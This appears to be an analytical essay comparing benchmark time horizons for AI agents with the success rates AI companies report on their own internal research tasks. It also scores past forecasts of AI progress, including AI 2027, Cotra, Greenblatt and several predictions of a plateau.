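AI companies can observe tasks that their own researchers need done. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported how often the company's coding agents succeeded at tasks staff had given them. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Its charts exclude uncertain outcomes, and the chart of success over time also excludes any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

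Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with the results because the definition allows human direction and sets no success rate.

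In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave figures for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models.

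These data come from real work, but they have weaknesses that METR's don't. Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks, so the human times are estimates. The classifier could also make mistakes, and OpenAI could count only tasks whose outcome it could determine. If clear-cut tasks leave clearer evidence of their outcome, even this sample over-represents them, as benchmarks do.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. It also finds that parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

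### Minutes instead of hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours. By his calculation, the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

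The benchmark side of this comparison is an extrapolation. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The chart he reproduces ends with METR's estimate of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Later models are better, so the ratio for October is probably above 15, but the higher figures depend on the rule continuing to hold.

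Differences in expertise could explain much of the rest. METR timed generally skilled programmers, but someone who works on a system every day can often finish the same task much faster. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, and he credits AI 2027's forecasters with warning of such a gap. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, a task that METR would list at nine hours might be listed at less than one in OpenAI's data. Naam replies that the gaps are far larger than tenfold. That is true, but a full tenfold correction would shrink them from 33-fold and 41-fold to about threefold and fourfold, leaving a fairly modest difference to explain.

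Impossible requests can also shorten the 80% horizon substantially. If a tenth of requests can't be completed, a model must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve like METR's with *β* = 1, that cuts the 80% horizon in half but the 50% horizon by only a fifth. If a fifth of requests were impossible, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam adjusts for this at OpenAI and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

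An agent doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time to be useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and giving the instructions and checking the result takes 20 minutes. Delegating saves the researcher about an hour on average. In an OpenAI survey, staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up a median of 40% of the team's members.

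### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which matters more than its size because it would mean that the benchmark overstates how fast AI is improving on real tasks. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the gap were constant, performance on real tasks would lag behind the benchmark by a fixed time, and he notes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings.

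OpenAI's published figures for March and October allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that every task in the shorter group is 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer group is 5.7 hours long, then draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

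The same data therefore support both sides. At 50% success, the horizon grew almost as fast as on METR's recent trend. At 80%, it hardly grew, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. (The 16 minutes in October matches Naam's adjusted figure partly by coincidence, since this calculation makes no allowance for impossible requests.)

The 50% result is more reliable than the 80% result. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could finish 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. That comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, whereas the 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would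 have been 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. Naam avoids some of this fragility by using OpenAI's more detailed chart, but his comparison covers only four months, long enough for about one doubling on METR's recent trend. If the share of impossible requests rose from zero to a tenth in that time, that would be enough to hide the doubling unless his adjustment allowed for the change.

The period was also unusual because on 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Research teams had to change how they worked, which could have affected both the tasks they gave to agents and the agents' success.

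Even in ordinary months, people change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring falls from four-fifths of the tasks to half, overall success falls from 68% to 52%, though the agents are no worse. According to OpenAI's September post, staff were delegating more high-level and longer work, which could lower success within each group of tasks. They were also delegating much more monitoring and technical help, which agents do well, and this could raise the overall rate. OpenAI itself warned, according to iXBT, that the mix may have changed as models improved. It could largely remove the effect of a changing mix by calculating success separately for each kind of task and averaging the results with the same weights every month.

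### What an agent's work is worth

Another approach compares the cost of having a person or an agent make the same improvement. METR (2026) calls its version the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce equal gains. The agent produces larger gains on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts partial improvements and includes the cost of computing.

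METR estimated how much work goes into speed gains on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so few easy improvements remain. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which sped up training by a combined 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up the results to match the contestants' accounts. METR's final estimate was 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

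Six models then worked alone to improve on a record set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each over five days. When METR reran their solutions to remove lucky results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gain, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He praised one of GPT-5.5's ideas but described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

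The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work is 2.5 times cheaper, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of more than 27 and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The agents found little during their first few hundred dollars of spending, so cheap human labour overtakes them almost immediately. A constant error in human costs can therefore distort the comparison between models, unlike a constant error in METR's human times.

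At METR's central estimate, $3,300 is little more than 1% of the roughly $250,000 of human labour behind the contest's records. METR concludes that agents working alone had barely affected progress on NanoGPT. But METR's agents probably spent money inefficiently, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The starting code also included some earlier improvements made by AI, which left less for the agents to find.

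Newer models seem to do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports the company's own runs on a related contest, in which Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap being measured and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and Opus 4.8's lasted three, but Fable 5 was also ahead after 24 hours.

These contests measure agents working alone, but most researchers work alongside agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 while making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that a newer model's gains can extend beyond test scores to helping people work. But the study covered only one easily measured task, and it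 had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped overall.

### When a constant gap is harmless

Suppose the horizon on real work is always the benchmark horizon divided by a constant *c*. Both then double in the same time *D*, and real work reaches every milestone later by

delay = *D* × log₂ *c*

With a doubling time *D* of four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 20 months, and a 3.3-fold gap means a delay of seven. The doubling time, the ranking of the models and any change of pace on the benchmark all carry over to real work. Claims about what agents can do now do not carry over, so a benchmark horizon of nine hours would not mean that an agent can reliably take over a day of a researcher's work.

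If AI's time horizon grows more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay between reaching a given horizon on benchmarks and reaching it on real work keeps growing. The next table starts in October 2026 with Naam's figures: an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on real work and a benchmark horizon 33 times as long. The benchmark horizon doubles every four months throughout and reaches a working month of 167 hours in early 2028.

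| Doubling time on real work | Gap after two years | Real work reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 times | November 2029 |
| 8 months | 264 times | December 2032 |
| 19 months | about 880 times | mid-2041 |

The last row uses the fragile 80% estimate above, so it illustrates how much the rate matters and is not a forecast. When the rates differ, faster progress on the benchmark does not necessarily mean faster progress on real work, and correcting the forecast once for today's gap is not enough because the gap changes over time.

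Forecasts of AI-driven research also depend on how quickly AI improves at different skills. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models research as requiring two kinds of judgement. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which results soon confirm or refute. The other is telling whether a measured gain has real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If it improves one-sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029. The 20-month difference comes entirely from the slower rate, which is an assumption.

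## How forecasts of the time remaining have fared

Forecasters have been predicting dates for AI milestones and plateaus for several years. Many of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked.

### How to score a date

The most direct score is the number of months between the forecast date and the date when the event happened. Many forecasts instead give a level for a fixed date, such as a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026. If the forecast is *f* hours, the measured horizon is *h* hours and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the forecast is behind by

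error = *D* × log₂(*h*/*f*)

If a forecast gives the best model a time horizon of 10 hours and the actual horizon is 20, the forecast is one doubling too low. That puts it four months behind if the horizon doubles every four months, or seven months behind if it doubles every seven.

Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve than METR's and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the pace while models were in that easier range might overestimate how fast horizons would grow afterwards.

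If a forecaster gives a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the outcome should fall outside it about 40% of the time, so a single miss does not show overconfidence. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

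A forecast should also beat a simple trend line, or the forecaster's judgement has added nothing. One measure of this is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ trend line's error)

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the line and negative for one that is worse.

Forecasts that aren't yet due can distort the record, because a milestone forecast can be proved too low before its deadline but not too high. If someone predicts a 24-hour horizon by December and a model reaches 40 hours in September, the forecast is already too low. A forecast of 100 hours can't be proved too high until the end of December. Plateau forecasts are similar, since a single new model can exceed a predicted ceiling, but confirming the ceiling takes a long time.

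### One year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.67 times by then, to about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Date when the line reaches 12 hours | Error in the date | When METR published the rate |
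|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | March 2027 | 13 months late | March 2025 |
| 4 months | 7.2 hours | May 2026 | 3 months late | March 2025, as a range of 3–5 months |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours | January 2026 | 1 month early | January 2026 |

The 89-day line comes closest, but nobody could have used it a year ahead, because METR published that rate one week before Opus 4.6 came out and had estimated it partly from models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The four-month line is a fairer example of a successful forecast. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, though only six data points supported it. The long-run rate rested on more data but gave the worst forecast of the three.

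The measurement is too imprecise to show which of the two faster lines was more accurate, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains both predictions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that its horizon on private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, which matches the four-month line almost exactly. The starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, even the 207-day line reaches 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

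A shorter test, which uses the 89-day rate only after METR had published it, is even less decisive. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the 89-day rate gives 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6's release date, and the 207-day rate gives 6.8 hours. Both forecasts were too low, but both fall within the interval because the two trend lines diverge too little in ten weeks.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons

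Forecasters had already underestimated progress on some benchmarks before METR's chart existed. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. The first predictions were for June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
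| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics but slightly overestimated progress on altered images. The MATH result alone would suggest that they generally failed to foresee progress, but the other results support that conclusion much less.

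In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The experts' median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% (a Brier score of 0.84), and the superforecasters 2.3% (0.95). On four AI questions in the tournament, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters 9.7%, so knowledge of the field helped, but neither group did well.

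More recent forecasters could start from METR's trend. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt extended it to the end of 2026 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. The extended trend gave time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, were at least 16 hours and about 4 hours. The model therefore reached both levels more than eight months earlier than the extended trend implied.

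In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a time horizon forecast she had made that January, before she joined METR. The old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because recent growth might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought this was much too low. She reported that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably.

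Second-hand reports of METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 40 hours. If the figure is the same at the end of the year, Cotra's median was 0.74 doublings too low, while a trend line forecast of 20 hours was one doubling too low. Her skill score would be about 0.26, meaning her adjustment would have removed about a quarter of the trend line's error. The outcome would be right at the edge of her range.

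In March, Cotra raised her guess for the horizon at the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in early September, it will reach 100 hours in late January 2027. Her first forecast was too low and her second may be slightly too high, though another model could still reach 100 hours sooner. Both forecasts will be hard to score precisely because METR changed its tasks during the year.

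She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, she scores 0.01 and someone who said 1% scores 0.0001. The difference is tiny, and one outcome can't show whether 10% was too high. A forecaster would need to make dozens of 10% predictions before anyone could check whether about a tenth of them came true.

### AI 2027 against events

The AI 2027 scenario offers a longer list of predictions, and its authors have graded the ones for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculate a pace of progress *p*, where *p* = 1 means that events kept up with the scenario. If the scenario started at time *S* and put an event at time *E*, the event should really come at

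*S* + (*E* − *S*)/*p*

In February 2026 they estimated *p* at about 65% for measurable predictions and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

AI 2027 places the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, lasting the whole year, which began 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the step runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delays, unless AI speeds up the research.

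The estimate also depends on the averaging method. The February estimate averages over categories of prediction, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would put the start of the step around May 2027. The forecasters published that figure and explained why they consider it a worse guide, but they were choosing the method for grading their own work.

The scenario AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The best score rose from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75% that August, about half the predicted gain. The prediction failed partly because of flaws in the test. OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could solve every sound problem on the benchmark and still score only about 84%.

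Another commenter in tdko's thread pointed out that a curve published with AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of that winter, reached 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. METR then put Mythos Preview at about four hours, roughly three months after the curve's date. The forecast was far too high in December, but judged by when a model reached four hours, progress ran at about 74% of the predicted pace, close to the authors' own July figure.

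Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model but that people could reasonably judge the team by it. He added that his own median had been later than the scenario's dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had also moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. The scenario's accuracy is therefore not an exact measure of how accurate its authors' own forecasts were.

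Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. Corrections to their model first pushed the expected arrival of a superhuman coder from 2027 to late 2029. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The update defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

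New measurements explain only part of that change. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, but he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Even if a trend line is exactly right, a milestone can come earlier or later than forecast if the forecaster misjudged where on the line it falls.

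Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, saying it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. That August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their forecast dates hardly changed. The method extrapolates the growth of the speed-up minus one. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles each year, the speed-up becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

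Three months later the forecast dates moved a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

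This looks like a serious miss, but the 1.7 is an estimate, and the low end of METR's range implies a speed-up of only about 1.2.

The same scenario can therefore be behind schedule on measurable predictions and ahead on AI's help with research. If Naam's comparison with company data is right, it is behind by a factor of more than 100 on the length of real tasks AI can handle. A single percentage can't fairly summarize the scenario's accuracy, because these quantities don't move together as forecast.

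In November, all the forecasters behind the update expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods still give different results.

| Method in the November update | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
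| Recent growth in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The forecast dates span about 16 months, and none has arrived yet. The methods share much of their evidence, so the dates could all be too early or all too late.

### Why dates can move later when models beat the trend

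Forecasts of general AI have sometimes moved later during periods of fast progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He did so even though the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically.

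He had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was faster than the old trend but slower than the fast scenario that had accounted for much of the probability he gave to an early date. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers for a year in which progress runs slightly above trend.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of such a year in this scenario | Probability after |
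|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth, automation before 2029 | 25% | 40% | 17% |
| Steady growth, automation in the 2030s | 45% | 80% | 62% |
| Long stall, automation after 2045 | 30% | 40% | 21% |

The chance of automation before 2029 falls, but a year of good results also makes a long stall less likely. Someone who follows only the first number would miss this and think the forecaster had become more sceptical about AI.

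The definition of the milestone can produce the same effect. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for the first general AI moved later during 2025 while models were scoring higher on benchmarks than forecast. To meet that question's definition, a single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on written tests and programming. Because the date also depends on robotics, fast progress in programming does little to bring it forward.

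Greenblatt later reversed his change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double his previous figure. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 did so again. He had also underestimated models' horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected these horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

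Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" (systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields) by early 2027 will soon provide another test. In November 2025, Greenblatt gave it a 6% chance and expected it to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. But Redwood Research notes that some of the company's statements sounded like "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50%, while others said only that it could happen. Without a stated probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

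### Forecasts of a plateau or slowdown

A plateau forecast can be scored only if it specifies a measure, a level and a date. Cole Wyeth, another commenter in tdko's thread, gave most of these in 2025. He expected growth in time horizons to turn into an S-curve soon and to fall behind even the slower, seven-month trend before models reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. That October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 hour 53 minutes, below GPT-5. Wyeth took this as support but warned that it was one data point and that he might be wrong. Four months later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, nearly four times what the seven-month trend predicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His forecast was wrong, and so was the ceiling of three and a half hours implied by Ge and colleagues' S-curve.

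A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". Progress continued, so the forecast, read plainly, was wrong. But the exception weakens the test, because a defender can call almost any improvement a breakthrough afterwards.

*METR Time Horizons* made a milder forecast in early 2026, with a best guess that growth would start to slow that year and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027. A commenter there already saw signs of slowing, because Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. That line would have reached about an hour and a half by April, when Mythos Preview arrived at about four hours. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November is also no slower than the pace the forecast started from. The predicted slowdown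 in 2026 therefore looks wrong, but the full return to seven-month doublings isn't due until the end of 2027.

In August 2025, Greenblatt also forecast a slowdown, though he didn't call it one. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, slower than the 135 days he had measured that year. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, that rate gives about 18 hours for September 2026. The reported figure was 40 hours. His forecast could still hold on average over the two years, but only if the horizon doubles less than once between September 2026 and August 2027.

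He also expected overall progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but changed his mind that spring. The ECI record rose by about 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025, then by about 12 more in the next nine months. On that measure, his original expectation was wrong and his revised one looks right so far.

Marcus argues that AI's doublings will stop just as a baby's do, since nobody expects a baby who doubled in weight in four months to weigh a trillion pounds by college. All exponential growth stops eventually, but his argument gives no date, so no result in 2027 or 2030 could count against it. In the same essay, he guessed that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the paid online jobs in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. People can check that guess, but it is about how capable one model is, so even a correct guess wouldn't show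 that progress had slowed.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes most of the recent gains to models using more computing power for each answer. The post concludes from this that the earlier pace should soon return. "Soon" is too vague to score, and the conclusion depends on Ord being right about the cause, which Greenblatt disputes.

| Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
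|---|---|
| Wyeth: horizons fall behind the seven-month trend before 8–16 hours | Missed |
| Redwood reader: plateau by the end of 2025 | Missed, apart from its exception |
| *METR Time Horizons*: growth begins to slow in 2026 | Missed on the figures so far |
| *METR Time Horizons*: seven-month doublings in 2027 | Not yet due |
| Greenblatt: 170-day doublings until August 2027 | Not yet due, well behind events |
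| Greenblatt: 2026 slower than 2025 | Missed on the ECI so far |
| Marcus: the doublings will end | No date |
| Ord's argument: return to the earlier pace soon | No precise date |

None of the slowdown forecasts in the table succeeded, but that doesn't show that such forecasts always fail. Most of the forecasters were writing within about a year of each other, and one year of fast progress counted against all of them. The eight forecasts are closer to one failed forecast about 2026 than to eight independent failures. Forecasts of very fast growth also failed when they came due in 2025, including AI 2027's four-hour curve.

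### Striking hits and misses

In *On AI 2027*, christyjestin (2025) writes that they would normally have laughed at a forecast of AGI in 2027, but read this one because Kokotajlo had made similar predictions in 2021 that now looked prescient. christyjestin adds that many of the 2021 predictions were a little off in timing or detail, and that such errors matter a great deal when a forecast is only two years out.

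A good forecasting record is evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than it seems when many people were making forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people each make five independent predictions. Twenty of them are skilled and get each prediction right 70% of the time, while the other 980 are right 30% of the time. On average, about 3.4 skilled forecasters and 2.4 of the others will get all five right. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 2% to about 59%, which is enough to justify paying attention to them but not to accept the next date they predict.

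Misses become famous in the same way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Critics still cite the failure, although one miss is little evidence about his other forecasts. People also bring up Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* whenever a new model does well. He objects that the essay was about the limits of making models larger, and that recent gains owe much to tools such as code interpreters. Few people who repeat the title check the essay's exact claim, which determines whether it was a miss.

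Trend lines also look better in hindsight because the ones that bent get little attention now. In the November 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warned that selection effects in finding METR's trend could be significant, since it had been used to make predictions for only a short time. People who now say the METR line held up usually mean that the points still rise steeply on a logarithmic chart. But extending the line METR drew in March 2025 gives a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 reached it.
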